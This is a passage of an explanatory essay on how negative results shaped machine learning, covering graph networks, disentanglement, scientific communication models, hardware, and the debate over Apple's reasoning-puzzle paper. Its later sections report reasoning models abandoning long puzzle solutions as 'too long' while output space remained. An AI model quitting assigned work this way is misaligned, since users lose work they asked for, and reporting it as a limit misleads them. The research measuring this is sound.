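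Xu and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. They included an older method that uses the test's colour counts directly, so it can distinguish at least as many graphs as GIN. Yet GIN was more accurate on the first Reddit collection (92.4% to 81.0%), while the older method was more accurate on one of the bioinformatics collections (86.0% to 82.7%). Something other than the ability to tell graphs apart must explain these gaps. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their theory doesn't directly address performance on new data. The theorem gave researchers a precise target, but some of the work that followed probably did more to increase models' provable ability to distinguish graphs than to improve their predictions.

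### Why the connectedness proof had a different reception

The failure on the ring and the triangles has much the same cause as the failure on Minsky and Papert's figures made of three bars. In both cases the machine processes only small neighbourhoods, and it can't distinguish one connected piece from two because their neighbourhoods look the same.

In 1969 the obvious next step was to add a hidden layer, but nobody could reliably train one. Backpropagation could train the new graph networks immediately, and a graduate student who read the 2018 papers could build a more expressive network and test it on public data with a single graphics processor.

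Xu and colleagues presented their limit as a guide to building better graph networks, while Minsky and Papert partly wanted to stop what they saw as a waste of money. Graph networks also had established uses that a theorem about unlabelled rings didn't affect. Because all these differences made the graph network result more likely to speed research up, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered. Having a training method seems to have mattered most, since without one even sympathetic readers in 1969 would have had little to try.

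### Why data alone cannot reveal its factors

A disentangled representation describes data with a separate number for each underlying factor. For pictures of a ball, one number might give its size and another its brightness. In the 2010s many researchers hoped a network could learn such a description from unlabelled pictures. Most used variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a few numbers and try to rebuild it from them.

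Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose that size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, and that each follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45° gives two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

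The variables u₁ and u₂ each have a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For these Gaussians, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. A world whose true factors are u₁ and u₂ could therefore produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, by converting u back into z before drawing each one. A learner can't determine from the pictures alone which pair is the true one. If its two numbers match size and brightness, they are disentangled when the true factors are z₁ and z₂, but a change in u₁ alone alters both numbers when the true factors are u₁ and u₂.

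Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix all the factors without changing their distribution. If the factors are Gaussian, a rotation does this because their cloud of points is round. If they are uniformly distributed, the points fill a square, and a rotation would turn it into a diamond that a learner could notice. But we can stretch each factor until it follows a Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Every point has then moved, but together they still fill the same square.

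They added that the task might still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem shows only that a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data. They asked researchers to state those assumptions.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods, training each at six settings from 50 random starting points on seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The setting and the random starting point seemed to affect the result more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no way to pick them out without labels. They also found no evidence that a disentangled representation reduces the number of examples needed for later tasks.

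The study used simple images, such as plain shapes on a patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, so its results may not carry over to ordinary photographs. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, emphasises that the six scores used to measure disentanglement did not always agree.

Locatello and colleagues released their code and more than 10,000 trained models, so other researchers could start from their results instead of repeating experiments that would have taken about two and a half years on one graphics processor. According to Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), he wrote the software with Olivier Bachem, who had also produced the first sketch of the impossibility proof. The group also explained the proof's implications for practitioners in *A Commentary on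 the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020).

Research then moved towards weak supervision, which gives the learner hints that are easier to obtain than full labels. In 2020 Locatello and several of his co-authors showed that pairs of pictures can be enough if only some of the factors differ within each pair. If the ball changes size but not brightness, a description that uses z₁ and z₂ changes in one number, while one that uses u₁ and u₂ changes in both. A learner can therefore look for the description in which the fewest numbers change. Neighbouring video frames often provide such pairs without any labelling.

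Weak supervision addresses the theorem but leaves open whether disentanglement is useful. A method could recover the true factors perfectly and still not help with later tasks. The 2020 version of the study states the finding on usefulness more cautiously, saying that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed. For a funder, this negative result may matter more than the theorem, because it concerns whether the goal is worth reaching.

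### A similar theorem that did not speed research up

Researchers in a neighbouring field had found almost the same limit twenty years earlier. Independent component analysis tries to recover signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones. If the mixtures are weighted sums and the signals are not Gaussian, the data determine the signals, apart from their order and scale. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that the data generally do not determine the signals when the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

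Hyvärinen was a leading researcher in the field and the theorem had a precise scope, but Locatello and colleagues say the lack of guarantees for curved mixing was a main limit on the method's usefulness and helped push researchers towards other approaches. In 2016 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka found a practical way round this for signals whose statistics change over time. They trained a network to identify which stretch of time each data point came from, and proved that this information could make the original signals recoverable. In 2020 Hyvärinen and others extended the idea to variational autoencoders, joining the two lines of work.

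| Negative result | Missing ingredient | Early practical repair | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, 1969 | A way to train hidden layers | Backpropagation, 1985 | 16 |
| Vanishing gradients, 1991 | A path that preserves error signals | LSTM, 1997 | 6 |
| Curved mixing of signals, 1999 | Extra information, such as time | Learning from changes over time, 2016 | 17 |
| Message passing on graphs, 2018 | Information about groups of nodes | Messages between groups, 2018 | 0 |
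| Disentangled representations, 2018 | Hints about the factors | Pairs of related pictures, 2020 | 2 |

Readers may be less likely to reject a whole approach when insiders state the scope of a result clearly, but the 1999 theorem shows that this doesn't guarantee quick progress. The two results with the shortest gaps before a repair came when researchers could use existing tools to turn the missing ingredient into a working program and test it with few resources. Both also appeared during the deep learning boom, when many more people could work on a repair. Five cases are too few to separate these influences, and researchers eventually found a repair in all five. Limits that nobody has overcome, or that led researchers to abandon a topic before anyone found a repair, are less likely to become well-known examples.

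## Why can one negative result move a whole field?

When researchers abandon an approach, they stop producing the evidence that could show they were wrong to abandon it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in 2007 and 2010 with computer models of scientists who choose between two methods and learn from one another's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his models and tests how widely his conclusions hold.

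### How two failures can end a search

Suppose everyone knows that an old method succeeds 50% of the time. A new method succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Researchers use whichever method looks better and revise their estimate of the new one after each trial. They can represent this estimate as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

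If everyone starts with Beta(2, 1), they estimate the new method's success rate at 2/3, so they all try it. One failure lowers the estimate to 2/4, equal to the old method's rate, and they try once more. A second failure lowers it to 2/5, and everyone goes back to the old method. Trials of the old method give no information about the new one, so the estimate stays at 2/5 permanently. Each trial of the new method fails with probability 0.4, so the probability of starting with two failures is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

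If the new method were really the worse one but began with two successes, people would keep using it and learn from later trials that it was worse. In this model, a mistaken rejection therefore tends to last longer than a mistaken acceptance.

If five groups never hear of each other's results, the probability that they all begin with two failures is about 1 in 10,000 (0.16⁵). But a group can also give up later, whenever its failures outnumber its successes by two. The probability that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. Groups that share every result immediately act as a single learner, so there is a 44% chance that they all give up. If they are isolated, that probability falls to (4/9)⁵, or about 1.7%, but the groups that give up never hear from those that persist.

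Zollman therefore studied communities in which scientists see some or all of their colleagues' results. In his 2007 model, the two methods succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, and each scientist tries the method they prefer 1,000 times per round. In some communities everyone sees all the results, and in others the scientists form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. The fully connected communities agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often.

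Zollman's 2010 model used beta distributions and gave the same result. It also showed that stubbornness can replace isolation, because scientists who start with extreme beliefs don't all give up after the same bad news. If they are both stubborn and poorly informed, however, they may never agree. He concluded that a community needs a period of disagreement that eventually ends.

### Palmer's search for stomach bacteria

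Zollman's historical example is research on the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected bacteria. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He had not used the silver stain that would have made the relevant species easy to see, so his result showed less than it appeared to. Interest in the bacterial explanation faded until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified *Helicobacter pylori* in the early 1980s. Discover magazine reported that they won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it can cause ulcers. Zollman suggested that doctors might have confirmed the bacterial explanation sooner if fewer of them had heard of or believed Palmer's result.

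Palmer's study plausibly caused research on bacteria and ulcers to fade, but this is hard to establish because he told doctors what many of them already thought. The stomach's acidity had made it seem a "virtual Sahara desert" for microbes (Dorer, Talarico and Salama, 2009, *Helicobacter pylori's Unconventional Role in Health and Disease*), so the research might have faded without his study.

### When does less communication help?

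Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's 2007 model with many other settings, simulating each at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected community was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community chose the better method in 99.12% of simulations and the ring in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected community.

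Limited communication helps only when it is hard to tell which method is better. This can happen because the community is small, each scientist collects little data at a time, or the methods are closely matched. In the worked example, the methods are far apart, but researchers decide after only two trials. If they ran 1,000 trials before deciding, a method with a 60% success rate would almost never appear worse than one with a 50% success rate.

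Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding data, even when the problem is hard. A community can demand more evidence before it rejects a method, or some of its members can keep testing both methods. They also cite two models in which more communication helps. In one, scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse, and in the other, participants only want to persuade others. A 2008 laboratory experiment gives Zollman some support, since less connected groups of people seemed to do better on harder searches.

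American neural network research in the 1960s may have met the narrow conditions under which Zollman's effect appears. It had three main groups, and their machines were slow and expensive to build. Machine learning today has many thousands of researchers who can run experiments cheaply, so a few unlucky results are much less likely to mislead everyone.

Zollman's model also fits experiments better than proofs. Repeating an experiment can show that an early result was bad luck, but no amount of repetition would have changed Minsky and Papert's theorems. Researchers could still misjudge what the theorems implied about networks with hidden layers. Once most of them had stopped working on such networks, they produced little new evidence that could correct that judgement. Zollman's point about lost evidence therefore applies to perceptrons, although his probabilities do not.

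### When everyone fails for the same reason

The figure of once in 10,000 holds only if the five groups fail independently. If they all use the wrong stain, or a computer that is too slow, they will all fail, even if they are kept apart.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that this has happened repeatedly in computing. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. An ordinary processor runs instructions in order and fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel. Training a network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which quickly overloads that channel. Graphics processors can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that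 recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Software also favoured symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which handle logical rules well but make neural networks awkward to program. Most of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s were designed for these languages too. Neural network researchers often had to write their own tools in lower-level languages.

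If Hooker is right, a failed experiment may reflect the equipment more than the model class. This fits the long wait between backpropagation and AlexNet, although AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs. It fits the 1960s less well, because Widrow's group had no reliable rule for training a hidden layer, and a faster computer would not have supplied one. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

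Sara Hooker expects ideas that don't suit existing chips to become harder to pursue as chips become more specialised. A new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for models that they expect people to keep using. This can hold back attempts to fix a model class's weaknesses. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to fix weaknesses in standard image networks, such as trouble recognising rotated objects. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that standard networks use. Researchers could easily drop such a fix before anyone had tested it at a useful size.

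*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same argument to language models. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of producing one word at a time. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware. They can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. A large company can do this more easily than a small group with an unpopular idea.

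### Dividing researchers between methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that even if everyone agrees on which method is most promising, a field may do better if some people work on another. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. The first has a 60% chance of success if all ten work on it and a 50% chance if five do. The second has a 30% chance if five work on it. If the methods succeed or fail independently, an even split gives a 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% chance that at least one method succeeds, compared with 60% if everyone works on the first.

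Researchers who consider only which method is more likely to succeed will all choose the first. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can prevent this. If ten people work on the first method and share the credit equally, each has a 60% chance of a tenth of the prize, or 6% of it on average. Someone working alone on the second method, with a 20% chance of success, has at least an 8% chance of being the only one to succeed and taking the whole prize. A selfish researcher may therefore choose the second method, which is also the better choice for the field.

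A negative result can upset this balance. It makes success with a method seem less likely, often for good reason, but it can also reduce the reward for succeeding. If reviewers accept a general verdict against the method, a researcher who makes progress with it may struggle to publish. If one agency supplies most of the money, as ARPA did for American AI, a researcher who disagrees with its officials has few other places to apply. A sponsor such as CIFAR can offset this by paying a small group to continue the work.

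The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a gloomier conclusion than Kitcher in a 2011 model, in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. The conclusions differ largely because of who gets the reward. Kitcher's lone researcher collects the prize, whereas someone who continues work on an alternative may benefit only other people, years later. Neural network research in the 1970s looks more like Acemoglu's case.

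### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure how widely AI researchers spread their efforts. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI by subject category and vocabulary. A program grouped words that tend to appear together into 750 topics, and they discarded 193 of these, mostly for being too general. They measured diversity in three ways, based on how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from each other.

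Two of the measures rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third, which ignores how many papers each topic attracts, mostly rose and levelled off earlier. The pattern was broadly the same with a different method of finding topics and with an equal number of papers from each year, though some of these checks showed a decline at the end.

Companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects on the server. When Klinger and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, those with a company author covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and graphics processors, while universities did more work on health and ethics. But MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations in the data, along with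 Google and Microsoft. The estimates for individual organisations were imprecise.

Their evidence that diversity stopped growing is stronger than their evidence that it declined. It also ends before the LLM boom and covers topics rather than model classes. If one team uses a transformer to read medical scans and another uses one to place advertisements, their papers count as different topics, so researchers could converge on a single model class while measured topic diversity rose. The timing also suggests that any narrowing came from the success of deep learning rather than from a negative result about something else. If most researchers depend on one model class, a sound negative result about it would affect more of them, and fewer would have an alternative ready.

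### Avoiding a field to protect a reputation

In a study of retractions, Azoulay and colleagues found that retracted papers lost 69% of their citations relative to similar papers. Related articles lost only about 6% of theirs, but an average field contained some 60 such articles. The average affected field lost about 75 citations in all, which is comparable to losing one of its most influential papers.

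Citations to related work fell by 14.4% in busy fields, where an unusually large share of the papers was recent, compared with 3.4% in other fields. To measure funding, the researchers added up the National Institutes of Health grants that papers in each field acknowledged. The funding gap between 411 affected fields and 778 fields around other papers in the same journals widened over time.

People might leave a field because they have learned that it has less to offer, or because they don't want colleagues to associate them with it. To separate these explanations, Azoulay and colleagues compared academic scientists with scientists at companies, who they assumed would care less about academic reputation. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers by similar amounts. Academics also cut their citations to related work, but company scientists hardly did. Fraud also did more damage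 to a field than honest mistakes that invalidated a paper just as thoroughly.

Both findings suggest that reputation matters, but they have other possible explanations. For instance, a proven fraud might lead people to suspect undiscovered fraud in related work and reasonably stay away. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that scientists were learning about a field's weak foundations.

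One of their examples shows how much a field can lose by avoiding all the ideas in a discredited paper. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed in *Science* to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted the paper within a year, amid findings of fraud. Other scientists then avoided everything the paper had suggested, and South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research for five years. In late 2007 a group at Harvard showed that some of the paper's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of producing such cells.

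In AI, SRI's trouble in selling its robot project to ARPA suggests that a reputation can follow people even after they change methods.

### Refutations that nobody reads

A field can also fail to react to a negative result that deserves attention. Journals attach a retraction notice to the paper itself, which helps explain why citations fall so sharply after a retraction. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the largest have no comparable way to correct the record, according to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). These conferences can't force authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and they don't usually attach corrections.

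Critics therefore often turn to blogs and social media, or say nothing. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He described the problem on Twitter but did not write a paper, because he thought the field would not value it. A published critique can also receive little attention. One article in the journal *Distill* disputed a well-known paper on adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that fool a network. It received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

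Delays in publishing negative results can also do harm. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers, published up to six years earlier, on deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. They concluded that many of the methods were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. Their critique won an award, so conferences sometimes recognise such work, but by then other researchers had spent years building on the results.

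Refutations can also correct a negative result that people have applied too broadly. A 2024 paper in *Nature* and several others argued that generative models would quickly deteriorate as they trained on text and images produced by earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that these papers trained each new model only on the output of the one before, which assumes that developers would discard all their older data.

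The difference is easy to see in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If each generation replaces the old data with the same amount of its own output, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If each generation adds its output to the existing data, the error it contributes shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The total is 1.55 times the original error after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that error. Generative models are far more complicated, but in experiments they also deteriorated little or not at all when the old data remained. Several people who proposed the refutations track also wrote papers on this side of the dispute, so they had an interest in how conferences treat such work.

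They propose a separate track at the main conferences, with its own standards for reviewers. Researchers whose paper is criticised would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original. They cite a precedent at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which created a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because its ordinary reviewing gave them too little credit. Earlier efforts with similar aims include a reproducibility challenge that began at another conference in 2018 and the certificates that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives to reproducibility studies. But these mainly check whether a result can be repeated. The papers on deteriorating models would pass such a check, and the dispute is about what their results imply.

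Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and that a refutation can itself be wrong. One group that attacked a defence against adversarial examples later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Their proposed track for critiques could also encourage petty or hostile submissions, which Schaeffer and colleagues try to prevent by requiring critiques to be rigorous and to address a paper's central claims. The track would give the most credit to critiques that overturn widely held beliefs. This would draw attention to important errors but tempt critics to claim a broader failure than they had shown.

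## How have limitation papers on large language models been received?

Negative results about LLMs are common. Kostikova and colleagues searched about 250,000 papers and found 14,648 on the models' limitations, published between 2022 and early 2025. Weak reasoning was the most common subject, ahead of poor generalisation and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods fluently. Apple published the best-known paper of this kind in June 2025, just after the period they covered, though the theory behind the reasoning problem is older.

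### The limit on answering at once

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class that complexity theorists call TC⁰.

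This class consists of the problems that shallow circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so it is a small perceptron with equal weights. The circuit's depth must stay the same for inputs of any length, but the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length. The circuit can therefore perform many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

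The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a shallow circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each number inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length n. For 1,000 tokens the logarithm is about 10, and ten bits have only 1,024 possible values. A circuit can therefore carry out any operation on such a number by looking up the answer in a table with one row per value. To combine information from all the positions, the circuit must add n numbers, which threshold circuits can also do at fixed depth. Each layer, and therefore any fixed number of layers, becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

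One problem is to find a ball under one of five cups after a long list of swaps. The obvious method is to follow the ball through the swaps in order. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes fewer rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the list. Most specialists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no setting of a transformer's weights can do so in one pass. Parity is easier, because Minsky and Papert's 1967 formula computes it in two steps.

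Merrill and Sabharwal stated clearly that their theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may solve short ones perfectly, and that it does not cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output. They also speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel would have similar limits, and that this might be a fundamental weakness of building ever larger models. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) later extended the theorem to transformers that use far more precise numbers than any practical model does.

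### What intermediate steps add

In practice, LLMs do read their own output. A model generates one token, adds it to the text and runs again. With a chain of thought, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer and can use them in later passes. For the cups, it can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain depends on how many steps the model may take for an input of length n:

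- With about log n steps, or ten for 1,000 tokens, it gains little. It still cannot tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, assuming that two complexity classes differ.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can imitate any finite-state machine, which covers the cups and the finite-state grammars that Chomsky studied.
- With a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n.

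Researchers showed what chain-of-thought steps make possible by designing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each generated token records one action of the machine. The transformer finds the symbol at the machine's current position by looking back for the last token that recorded a change there. The design requires slight changes to the standard transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T steps are enough to compute anything a circuit of T gates can.

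These proofs concern what a model can compute, not what it learns in training. Merrill and Sabharwal added that so many passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. Both the limit and the way around it still hold. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

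Current models also do much worse on some tasks when they have to answer without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (2026) reports such tests on models up to GPT-5.5. On one set of problems, scores rose only from 19% for GPT-4 to 41% for Claude Opus 4.7, and on another no model scored above 1%. These results do not confirm the theorem, because it implies nothing about inputs of any particular length.

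### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that already use the repair. Developers train these "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers, who worked at Apple, distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions in training. For example, models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on it. Shojaee and colleagues turned to four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step:

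- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
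- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Most experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. The accuracy tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

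On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On puzzles beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

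Two other findings were harder to explain. Giving the models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of the larger river crossings.

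*The Illusion of Thinking* concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles represent only a narrow range of reasoning tasks. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the paper. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called it "pretty devastating to LLMs". The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, and said its title had attracted people who already considered LLMs overhyped.

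### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the results reflected the design of the experiments rather than the models' ability to reason. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen ran the tests.

One objection concerned the length of the answers. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move. The third column of the table applies this estimate to the Tower of Hanoi. The last column gives the chance of a perfect solution for a player who gets each move right 99% of the time.

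| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no error at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

With 64,000 tokens, a model can write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 discs but not for 13 or more, so failures above 12 discs show nothing about reasoning. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the solution needs only a small fraction of those tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this in a revised version and argued that the models were stopping early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

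Lawsen's second objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across under the rules. Apple's researchers had marked models as failing these puzzles.

He also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. The program is a textbook exercise that the models had almost certainly seen in training, so the test shows that they know the algorithm. Apple's experiment tested whether they could carry it out.

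In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus replied that Lawsen's comment contained mathematical errors and had started as a joke, as Lawsen had admitted. Both points were fair, but the impossible river crossing puzzles in Apple's paper were a real mistake. The exchange took place on a preprint server and blogs, and the proposed refutations tracks would offer another venue for such disputes.

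### Apple's answer

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and maintained that their main findings still held. They pointed out that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of space. In River Crossing, the models were already failing with three pairs, which is a solvable puzzle.

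They also tested whether long answers fail because models choose each token partly at random. They removed the randomness from R1, and its accuracy still collapsed. It did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% with randomness. This rules out random token choice as the main cause. But a model without randomness can still make wrong moves, so the test does not rule out an accumulation of small errors.

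Such an accumulation of errors would look like a sudden collapse. In the table above, the player is equally accurate on every move, yet the chance of success falls from 73% with five discs to 8% with eight, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disc. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) treats an abrupt collapse as a sign that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning. But the paper's own formula for the Tower of Hanoi gives the chance of success as the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves, which predicts an abrupt collapse for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

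However, a constant error rate cannot explain all the results. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move for any large number of discs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 discs and failed before move 50 with 12. A constant rate also does not explain why the chains of thought became shorter.

### Replications and later models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position already reached. This kept every answer short, but the model still struggled at around eight discs, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved discs back and forth indefinitely without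 breaking a rule.

Gemini succeeded on solvable river crossings with as many as 100 pairs, but those crossings used a boat for four, which makes the result less impressive. One pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, with every actor always staying with their own agent, so the solution is long but repeats the same two trips. This method does not work with a boat for three, and Gemini had the most trouble with four and five pairs. Apple's researchers had a reasonable case for leaving out the larger boat.

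Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested Lawsen's idea that models stop early. They ran six reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, all within the models' output limits, and collected 1,585 attempts. A panel of LLMs read the chains of thought and separated failures where the model abandoned the puzzle as too long from those where it tried and got it wrong.

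| Model | Failures by giving up | Failures by error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The first two are the reasoning models that Apple studied most closely, so Lawsen was probably right about most of their failures. Newer models in the table mainly failed by making mistakes, as Apple's researchers had thought.

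A model that gives up might have failed even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model on successful solutions that contained no complaints about length, then tested it on numbers of discs not seen in training. It gave up about half as often, but its accuracy rose only from 76.7% to 83.3% with five discs and from 3.3% to 6.7% with seven, so it still failed on most puzzles with seven discs.

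Stronger models can solve harder puzzles, but they still fail above some level of difficulty. Utsho and colleagues tested models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro produced valid solutions in about 80% of cases and stayed reliable up to level five or six on most puzzles, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke down between levels one and three. Their paper is a weak source in some respects; for instance, it lists sizes for several commercial models without explaining where the figures come from. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which solved all five instances of normal difficulty and none of the five hard ones on logic puzzles such as Tents, Keen and Dominosa.

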